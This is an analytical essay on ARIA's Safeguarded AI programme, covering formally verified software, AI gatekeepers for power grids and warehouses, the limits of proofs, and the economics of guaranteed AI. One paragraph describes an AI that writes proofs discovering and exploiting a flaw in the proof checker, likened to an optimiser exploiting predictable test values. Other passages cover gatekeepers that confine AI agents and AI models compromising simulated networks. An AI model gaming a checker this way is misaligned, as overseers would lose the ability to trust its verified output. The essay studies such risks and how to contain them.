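Engineers had shown that such proofs could protect real machines long before ARIA changed course. From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the HACMS programme, which Fisher led. Its teams built verified flight-control software for vehicles including a manned helicopter. Ammann writes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that expert attackers could not break it. That is strong evidence that the software resists attack, but proving that a helicopter will clear a hillside in a gust of wind is a different problem.

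One of the verified components in HACMS was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of the memory. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years by ARIA's count, and 20 by Anthropic's. At ARIA's rate of about 340 lines per person per year, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because the effort has tended to grow faster than the program. This effort is the main reason most of the software industry never adopted formal verification.

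AI has made proofs much easier to find. ARIA cites *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), in which Bursuc and colleagues gave general-purpose language models formal specifications and asked for programs, along with proofs that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. In 2026 the organisation that develops Lean used a general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in nearly every computer. The new version comes with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original exactly.

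*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports a much more extensive project, carried out with a partner called Theorem. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse), after repairing bugs in some of them. Less than a year earlier, Dalrymple had predicted that general-purpose models would learn to do this work by themselves, and on this evidence he was right to cancel the £18 million competition.

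The theorems are narrower than "123 verified libraries" might suggest. For example, one proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or programs that use the library in other ways. A program can also give wrong answers without making a memory error. The proof of seL4 was more ambitious because it showed that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, so the costs of the two efforts are not fairly comparable. But ruling out memory errors in so many libraries is useful, since attackers rely heavily on these errors.

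### Where the program text ends

A proof about a program assumes that the machine carries out the program as written. ARIA points out that a compiler can introduce errors, and that the behaviour of processors is often specified only in prose documents hundreds of pages long. Engineers can extend the proof downwards to the compiled program, the processor's instructions and eventually the circuit design. Each extension gives attackers one less place to work, but somebody always has to trust the physical equipment below the last verified layer.

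Timing is one thing the text leaves out. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. It accepts the right password and rejects all others, as its specification requires. But a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker with a precise clock can find the letters one by one. That takes at most 208 guesses (8 × 26) instead of about 209 billion. Engineers can prevent this by making every check take the same time, provided somebody has included time in the model. ARIA's sample project for a verified TLS server, the software that secures connections to websites, excludes such leaks from the proof, along with the hardware and the operating system.

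The specification can also be incomplete. The theorem about zlib would hold for a program that "compresses" each file by leaving it unchanged. Users of a compression library would notice that their files weren't getting smaller, but a missing line in the specification of an access system for thousands of employees is harder to notice. Ammann regards getting specifications and assumptions right as one of the hard problems that remain, and making proofs easier to produce does not solve it.

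The model also leaves out people. A proof that a server admits only users with the right password doesn't help when an employee gives the password to a convincing caller. ARIA excludes such deception from its argument, along with badly configured systems and tampering by suppliers. It estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. Even flawless proofs would therefore leave more than half of the damage, although defenders would have more time to deal with it.

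The proof checker is a further weak point when an AI writes the proofs. An AI that has learned to get proofs accepted may come across a flaw in the checker and exploit it, much as the optimiser that Krentsel and colleagues described exploited predictable test values. ARIA therefore lists a verified proof checker among its possible targets. Although models are most trustworthy in software, ARIA is paying for tests as well as proofs. It budgeted £2 million to £3 million for the independent attackers, who can watch the builders at work throughout each cycle.

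In two of ARIA's other sample targets, the gatekeeper consists only of software. One would route everything an AI produces through a fixed series of checks, with a proof that no output can bypass them. The proof would not cover whether the checks themselves are adequate. The other would give each AI agent a list of files, tools and network addresses, with a proof that the agent can use nothing else, even if an attacker has taken it over. Neither gatekeeper needs a model of the outside world, so both are much easier to verify than a grid controller's gatekeeper. But if the list includes a switch in a substation, the software will let the agent throw the switch even when doing so is dangerous.

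### Intruders in a verified grid

The proofs about grids and warehouses assume that the equipment receives only commands the gatekeeper approved, an assumption their designers seldom need to write down. In the example of the street with a battery, the houses draw 0.6 and the gatekeeper lets the battery charge at no more than 0.2. If an intruder gets into the network and sets the battery to charge at 0.6, the total load is 1.2. Even by the simple formula, the voltage falls to 0.93, below the limit of 0.95. The proof about the gatekeeper's commands is still valid, but the battery is no longer following them.

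Loosening the world model to include an intruder who can send the battery any command does not help much. The voltage may then fall too low whatever the gatekeeper decides, so the verifier can't approve anything. Engineers could make the model sound again by installing a battery that is physically unable to charge faster than 0.2, but then it could not charge faster on evenings when the houses use little. For most equipment, it is more practical to keep the intruder out and treat that as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

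An intruder can also do more damage than an ordinary fault. The N-1 rule covers only single failures, because independent failures rarely coincide. But an attacker can switch off the three most important power stations at once. If the runtime monitor and backup controller use the same network, the attacker can also feed the monitor normal readings and disable the backup.

AI is making such attacks easier. ARIA notes in its call that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and that Claude Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reported that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network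 in every completed run. However, the models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra starting access.

In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall as the programme's first demonstration. A firewall is a program at the edge of a network that decides which messages may pass. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their commands over dedicated wires, but many of those connections now run over the internet. ARIA's idea is to secure such a connection. For the battery, a suitable theorem would be that only commands from the control room's computer get through, provided the encryption is sound and nobody has stolen the keys.

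That theorem would prove the premise that the gatekeeper's proof assumes, and an operator could add the firewall without replacing old equipment. But this would not make the grid model more accurate. The plants that disconnected in Spain did so because of their own relay settings, and a perfect firewall would not have stopped any of them. Software verification can therefore protect a physical guarantee from attackers, but engineers would still have to find out how the equipment behaves.

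The firewall is still a proposal. The 2026 call covers verified components that protect the boundaries of infrastructure networks, but none of its six sample targets is a firewall. The closest are the TLS server, an SSH server (which lets administrators control computers remotely), and a system that decides which devices may join a private network.

ARIA planned to fund three to six teams of builders and one of attackers, starting in September 2026. By mid-October it was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices, and was still accepting proposals. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as the cut-off for the next batch and £2.5 million to £3.5 million as the award for each team of builders. Eight awards of that size would total £20 million to £28 million, which is the whole budget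 or more. Unless some of the grants are smaller, ARIA will need a larger budget for any further awards.

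## How much useful and competitive capability remains

In its 2024 call, ARIA hoped to refute the claim that AI with safety guarantees is worth no more to the economy than ordinary AI. It later cancelled the phase that would have put gatekeepers to use, so nobody has tested that claim in practice. Supporters have only estimates, which cover different periods and measure different things.

| Figure | Area | Period | What it measures |
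|---|---|---|---|
| £3.1 billion | Britain | One year (2025–26) | Total cost of balancing the grid |
| £2.0 billion | Britain | One year (2025–26) | The part of that cost due to full power lines |
| $270 billion | World | Total to 2040 | Investment that flexible demand could avoid, with or without AI |
| $80 billion | World | Each year, 2016–40 | Possible savings from digital technology in power plants and networks |
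| $110 billion | World | Each year by 2035 | Possible savings from AI in running and maintaining power plants |
| Billions of pounds | One domain | Not stated | Value at full deployment that ARIA required in 2024 |
| Hundreds of millions of pounds | One domain | Each year | Value in mature deployment that ARIA looks for in 2026 |

### What the estimates measure

In his 2025 article on blackouts, Dalrymple wrote that Britain spends over £3 billion a year on balancing electricity supply and demand. That is still about right. The *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, gives a cost of £3,093 million for the year to March 2026, excluding some winter contingency costs.

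Dalrymple argued that operators waste renewable energy because they don't know how close they are to a blackout, so they leave wide margins. That explains part of the cost of balancing the grid, but a shortage of power lines explains more. When the lines out of Scotland are full, NESO pays Scottish wind farms to produce less and power plants further south to produce more. According to pv magazine's *Grid balancing costs up 10% in Great Britain*, such constraints accounted for £1.7 billion of the £2.7 billion that balancing cost in 2024–25. *Grid lock* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) gives £2.0 billion for 2025–26 and cites a NESO forecast of £3.9 billion for 2027. In March 2026 alone, NESO had wind farms hold back about 1.5 terawatt-hours, roughly a sixth of what they could have generated.

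Software cannot build power lines, but it may let operators use existing ones more fully. If an AI saved 5 per cent of the £2.0 billion and 10 per cent of the remaining £1.1 billion, it would save about £210 million a year. Those percentages are guesses, but they show how an AI that works well can still save only hundreds of millions of pounds from a cost of billions.

That gain would also be before costs. NESO's *Balancing costs* warns that reducing balancing costs may require investment elsewhere in the electricity system, so customers' bills may not fall by the same amount. The net saving can be much smaller. Modo Energy, a data company, looked at power from Scottish batteries that NESO later had to reverse because lines were full. It estimates that between December 2024 and April 2026 this power saved £29 million by lowering wholesale prices, but reversing it cost £25 million, leaving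 a net saving of £4 million.

The University of Oxford cites the $270 billion figure as a possible saving in "network reinforcement costs" when describing SAGEflex, its project on coordinating home batteries and heat pumps. It credits the figure to 3DEN, an initiative of the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *Digital Demand-Driven Electricity Networks Initiative* repeats the number, but it comes from the IEA's 2017 report *Digitalisation and Energy*. That report estimated that homes and businesses could provide 185 gigawatts of flexibility by changing when they use electricity, which is about the generating capacity of Australia and Italy combined. It estimated that this would avoid $270 billion of investment in "new electricity infrastructure", which can include power stations as well as networks. The report's press release, *Digitalisation set to transform global energy system*,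 gives 2040 as the date by which a billion households could take part.

$270 billion spread evenly from 2017 to 2040 is about $11 billion a year worldwide. Britain uses roughly 1 per cent of the world's electricity, so its proportional share would be about $110 million a year. The saving also doesn't depend on AI, since a simple timer or a cheap night tariff can shift car charging to later hours.

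The IEA's $80 billion a year comes from the same 2017 report but covers different savings, such as fewer breakdowns and longer-lasting equipment. Its more recent figure of $110 billion a year does concern AI. The IEA says the electricity sector could save that much by widely adopting existing AI applications, and according to an article in RiEnergia, the savings would come from operating and maintaining power plants. An AI that predicts when a turbine needs repair could contribute to those savings without controlling a grid.

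ARIA's earlier figure of billions and its later figure of hundreds of millions may be compatible. The 2024 call did not state a period, and a domain worth £300 million a year is worth £3 billion over ten years. Both figures are conditions for choosing problems, not measurements of what a gatekeeper has saved.

### The gain over existing methods

To find the gain from AI, an operator has to know what would have happened without it. This is harder than it sounds, because the weather and the price of gas change balancing costs far more than most software could. NESO has a formula, fitted to the previous three years, that estimates what each month should have cost:

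cost = 28.76 + 0.87 × price + 23.51 × wind

In the formula, cost is in millions of pounds, price is the average wholesale price in pounds per megawatt-hour, and wind is the month's wind generation in terawatt-hours. In March 2026 the price was about £98 and wind farms generated 7.1 terawatt-hours, so the formula gives £281 million. The actual cost was £373 million. NESO says it was higher partly because more of the wind than usual was in Scotland, behind the full transmission lines.

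Over the year, the actual monthly cost differed from the formula's figure by an average of £48 million. An AI that reduced balancing costs by 5 per cent would save about £13 million in an average month, too little to detect in the monthly totals. A fair trial would have the AI and the existing software plan the same hours from the same data and then compare the two plans.

Britain's grid is already very safe. In March 2026, NESO recorded no voltage excursions and no occasion when the frequency was more than 0.3 Hz from its target for over a minute. A new controller can't improve on zero, so it would have to show its value by being equally safe and cheaper, or by preventing disasters so rare that a trial would be unlikely to include one.

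It seems the grid could be run more cheaply. NESO's skip rate measures how often its control room passes over a cheaper offer and accepts a more expensive one. In March 2026 it was 30 per cent, excluding actions taken to relieve the network. Some skips have good technical reasons, such as a battery that would soon run flat, but better dispatch software could probably avoid others. But this is ordinary optimisation, which NESO can pursue without a proof.

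Companies are also already making some of the promised savings. UK Power Networks' *DSO Panel Report 2025/26* (2026) claims £223 million of benefits for the year, 23 per cent more than the year before, from measures that include paying customers to be flexible and reducing outages. National Grid's *DSO Performance Panel Report* claims £271 million for its own regional networks. NESO reports that working with the owners of the transmission lines saved £536 million in constraint costs in the last quarter of 2025–26. These are the companies' own estimates, and they don't show whether, or how much, AI contributed. But a guaranteed AI system would have to improve on operators who already do this, so it can't be credited with the whole saving from flexible demand.

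Measured gains from AI are scarce. The IEA calls the broader effect of AI on energy "hard to quantify", and its 2026 report finds that the sector is still struggling to adopt AI tools, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. In logistics, the best-known figure is the 10 per cent improvement in travel time that Amazon expected from DeepFleet, but Amazon has not explained how it measured this. The learned priorities that Zheng and colleagues tested raised a simulated warehouse's output by 25 per cent over random priorities. The agents that Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn trained in the GradMAP study saved about 12 per cent compared with a network whose batteries sat idle. Good existing software would presumably have beaten both baselines, so operators who already use it would gain less, and how much less is still unknown.

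Batteries give some idea of what a successful addition to the grid achieves. Modo Energy estimates that over the same 17 months they saved more than £47 million in the Balancing Mechanism, the market in which NESO buys last-minute changes in supply. That saving is useful, but it is far below £3 billion and comes to about £2.8 million a month, or 1 per cent of the cost of balancing.

### What the guarantee costs

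A guarantee usually takes back some of the gain, because a gatekeeper blocks some actions that would have been both cheap and harmless. If the AI reduces costs by a fraction g and the guarantee then raises them by a fraction c, the final cost is (1 − g)(1 + c) times the original. The guaranteed system beats the existing baseline only if

c < g / (1 − g)

An AI that saves 10 per cent can therefore afford a guarantee that adds up to 11 per cent.

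In the simulations for *GridAnchor*, the safety filter added 17 per cent to the cost of running the grid. To break even, the AI behind such a filter would have to run the grid for 14.5 per cent less than existing methods before filtering, and no measured gain in grid operation comes close to that. The voltage penalty in GradMAP added about 6 per cent on the day tested and provided no guarantee. Supply chains can be worse, since a medicine wholesaler who does not assume a normal distribution must hold about twice as much stock for the same 1 per cent risk of running out.

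Warehouse robots are the encouraging case. Berndt and colleagues cut simulated journey times by up to 25 per cent while keeping their safety proof. The methods they improved on also offered guarantees, so the result doesn't measure how much performance is lost by requiring one. It does show that a gatekeeper can leave plenty of room for optimisation when stopping is always safe.

Comparing a guaranteed AI with an unguarded one may be the wrong test, though, because today's operators pay for safety too. They run power plants at part load in case another plant fails, and they leave capacity unused on power lines. A proof that allowed smaller margins would save money, which is the best economic argument in Dalrymple's article.

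For example, a line might be able to carry 1,000 MW, but the operator limits it to 800 MW in case a neighbouring line fails and its power shifts across. Large batteries at both ends could reduce the flow within seconds of a failure. If a gatekeeper can prove that the batteries will respond in time, the operator might raise the limit to 900 MW. Constraints in 2024–25 affected 13.5 terawatt-hours and cost £1.7 billion, or about £126 per megawatt-hour. At that price, an extra 100 MW during 2,000 congested hours a year is worth about £25 million.

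The proof assumes that the batteries respond as modelled, which depends on the kind of settings that NERC found to be wrong in many American records. If the engineers will vouch for only half of the batteries, the limit rises to 850 MW and the saving is halved. Spending money on equipment inspections could therefore bring a direct return, which it doesn't when the operator keeps the old margin.

### Work outside the limits

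Limiting AI to these domains would exclude most of what general AI can do, even if the savings within them were large. Ammann accepts that conversation would be excluded. Management would be partly covered, since ARIA's 2024 list includes construction scheduling and the dispatch of work in hospitals. A verifier can confirm that no crane is booked for two building sites at once. But a site manager also settles arguments, judges whether a subcontractor is telling the truth and decides when to warn the client about a delay. In a laboratory, a verifier can check the bookings but can't determine which hypothesis is worth testing. Mathematics is an exception because its product is the proof, which a verifier can check.

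General AI is improving quickly at freelance work, which is outside the limits. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 per cent.

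A score of 41.3 per cent means that the best agent still fails on most projects. It doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3 per cent of all freelance work, let alone of the economy's work. Clients can usually tolerate the failures because they can look at a bad design and reject it, so general AI can be useful in freelance work long before it is reliable. A grid controller with the same success rate would be worthless, because its mistakes could cause a blackout before an operator had a chance to reject them.

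A proof would add little to most freelance projects. If a client orders a promotional video, a verifier could check that it lasts 60 seconds and uses the right file format, but the client mainly wants it to be good. Allowing only provably safe AI would mean giving up nearly all of this work, and the loss would have been far larger at the second score than at the first. A company that used guaranteed AI for its machinery and general AI for its videos would lose nothing. The loss therefore depends on whether guaranteed AI is meant to replace general AI or work beside it, and its supporters have not always agreed on this.

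In the online discussion of Ammann's essay, a commenter who had done part of a PhD on program synthesis asked what fraction of economically valuable work the stricter version would cover, if people used dangerous AI only for tasks where they could prove that an answer is both correct and unique. Nobody seems to have answered with a number.

The gains can be roughly estimated, though not the value of the work itself. If each of the twenty areas on ARIA's 2024 list produced gains of £500 million a year, the total would be £10 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of Britain's roughly £3 trillion economy. That estimate is generous, because several of the areas fail ARIA's own tests. But the gain from improving a service understates how much people depend on it. Balancing the grid, for example, costs about 0.1 per cent of the economy, but most of the economy would stop without it.

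The commenter's uniqueness condition would shrink the share further, because even the tasks best suited to a gatekeeper, such as grid dispatch, rarely have only one acceptable answer.

### Restricted tools against general agents

Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that restricted "tool AI", which performs the tasks it is given and has no goals of its own, is unstable and uncompetitive. It is unstable because people can easily turn a powerful tool into an agent, for example with a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out that step. The usual reason for thinking it uncompetitive is that an agent can keep working while a tool's user is still deciding what to ask.

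Omohundro replies that society doesn't need AI with uncontrolled agency. He thinks an AI that accepts only formal descriptions of problems and returns solutions with proofs can do just as well on any problem people want solved. He adds that developers wouldn't have to give up machine learning.

A gatekeeper checks the AI's proposed action, not how the AI arrived at it, so a grid operator can put the best available general model behind the gatekeeper and replace it when a better one appears. In a well-modelled domain, the guaranteed system therefore doesn't have to use a less capable AI than its rivals. Its disadvantages are the time needed to find proofs, the safe actions it can't prove safe, and the cost of the world model.

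The claim about any problem people want solved is much less convincing, because writing the formal description can be most of the work. If an engineer spends 80 hours specifying a controller that then makes a decision every 15 minutes, the effort comes to about eight seconds per decision over the first year. A freelance project happens once, so all 80 hours would go into one job, which the client might have finished in less time. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that real clients paid for, and few clients could describe what they want in a formal language.

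On stability, Omohundro largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds. He thinks the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, because governments could regulate those. But he cites DeepSeek's R1 and Microsoft's rStar-Math as signs that even small models running on phones may become capable enough to do harm. He proposes building infrastructure that powerful AI can't subvert, whether or not developers intended that AI as a tool. That is a sensible aim, but it means accepting that restricted AI won't be the only powerful AI.

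### Generality through many narrow systems

Ammann accepts that each guaranteed system will be narrow, but argues that one workflow could still achieve a good deal of generality by producing many such systems for different settings. Dalrymple described a similar plan in 2025, in which frontier AI inside a secure facility would produce narrower applications, each for a particular setting such as one power grid.

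Whether this works depends largely on the cost of each additional system. In its abandoned second phase, ARIA planned to divide £8.2 million among two to four full-time teams, each of which would build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. Adding the cost of the average pilot gives a rough estimate of £2.6 million to £4.6 million per application, excluding the shared tools. A domain worth £300 million a year would repay the higher sum in under a week, while a factory process worth £50,000 a year would take about 92 years.

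If AI made the work a hundred times cheaper, the factory would recover its £46,000 in about 11 months. Ammann expects AI assistants to help people draft world models, suggest corrections and find surprising consequences of a specification, much as they already help programmers. ARIA is also trying to create a common language that lets engineers combine and reuse models. It compares this ambition to the relational model of 1970, which gave companies a standard way to organise data and led to the database language SQL.

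These tools would save more work in writing a model than in checking whether it is true. Somebody still has to read the settings on a relay or measure how long a supplier takes to deliver, and the answers from one site may not apply to the next. Dalrymple gives the example of an application made for a specific power grid. Spain's grid obeys the same physical laws as Britain's, but engineers would have to collect its data separately.

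Narrow systems can also undermine each other. A grid's gatekeeper might cut off a district to save the rest of the network, while the gatekeeper of a vaccine store in that district relies on a safety proof that assumes the power stays on. The vaccines would then get too warm even though both systems' proofs are valid. With 100 systems, there are 4,950 pairs that could conflict this way. A common modelling language could help engineers find the conflicts if companies shared their models with each other. However, HASH found that suppliers are often unable or unwilling to share data.

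Even a thousand narrow systems would handle only tasks that somebody had modelled in advance. Ammann's argument therefore applies well to work that many organisations repeat in similar form, such as running cold stores or water pumps, but it is weak when a customer wants help today with something nobody foresaw, which is where general agents are most useful.

### Who would pay for a proof

A guaranteed system that costs a little more could still succeed if buyers, regulators or insurers rewarded the guarantee. The University of Oxford says that the lack of safety guarantees keeps network operators from adopting learning agents. ARIA made a similar problem one of its criteria, and in 2026 it warned that society may miss out on useful AI because people don't trust it. Both claims are plausible, but they come from a research team and a funder with an interest in guarantees. The slow adoption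 that Eco-Business describes could also have other causes that a proof wouldn't fix, such as old equipment or poor data.

Regulators in some fields reward numerical assurances. Dalrymple mentions that nuclear standards often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. The FDA will rely on a drug trial only if the company controls the trial's false-positive rate. In both cases, a company may not be able to sell its product without the number, even at a lower price than its rivals.

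Britain's grid regulator, Ofgem, offers a weaker incentive. NESO reports 16 measures of its performance, from balancing costs to outages of critical systems, but none covers how thoroughly its software has been verified. Ofgem has also stopped judging NESO's balancing costs against a fixed benchmark, although NESO still publishes the comparison. Ofgem does pay for results on power lines. Anthony at GridteamAI describes a scheme covering 26 transmission projects worth £19.8 billion, in which the owner earns a reward for each day a line is early and pays a penalty for each day it is late. Ofgem could design a similar reward for an operator that proves it can safely use more of an existing line, and could fund it from the savings in constraint costs.

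A regulator would first need a way to assess the proof. ARIA lists this as an unsolved problem, because the regulator has to know that the proof is about the system actually in use, and the vendor may not want to reveal how that system works. Cryptographic methods may let the vendor show that a valid proof exists without disclosing the details. These methods would not show that the world model is right, so the regulator would still need engineers who understand the grid.

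An insurer would want to know how much a guarantee reduces expected losses. If the guarantee adds 1 per cent to Britain's balancing costs, it costs about £31 million a year. If a national blackout does £3 billion of damage, the guarantee must prevent about one every 97 years to break even. It might, but insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and no gatekeeper of the kind ARIA planned has controlled a grid long enough to produce such records. Most of the £3 billion would also fall on households and businesses, so the operator that bought the guarantee would pay the full cost but receive only part of the benefit, unless a regulator made up the difference.

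### Guarantees in a world of general AI

Investment is going into general models. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75 per cent in 2026. The 2025 figure is about 5,000 times ARIA's entire budget for *Safeguarded AI*. Much of the investment is in data centres that can serve any customer, so these companies have little reason to limit their models to tasks with a safety proof.

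An agreement could remove the disadvantage of being restricted, because a developer loses nothing to rivals who accept the same limits. Ammann thinks guarantees could make agreements easier to reach. For example, two developers who distrust each other might agree to cap the computing power used to train a model. If each could prove that its data centre had stayed below the cap, without revealing what it was training, neither would have to rely on the other's word. Such proofs need no model of biology or human behaviour, although they do need hardware that nobody has tampered with. But the developers first have to want an agreement, and ARIA now thinks international consensus on gatekeepers is unlikely to come in time.

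Without an agreement, a gatekeeper protects only the equipment it controls. A water company that puts its pumps behind a gatekeeper is safer from its own AI, but not from somebody else's. One supporter of the approach, commenting on Ammann's essay, compares guarantees to some of the slices in a stack of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but few holes go all the way through the stack. The commenter concedes that this makes "guaranteed safe AI" a misleading name.

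Hatfield-Dodds, who rejects the main claims of guaranteed safe AI, also likes using formal tools to complement and extend current practice. On that view, a water company can use a verified pump controller alongside a general agent, without having to choose between them. The agent can write the company's reports and propose changes to the pumping schedule, and the gatekeeper has to check only the schedule.
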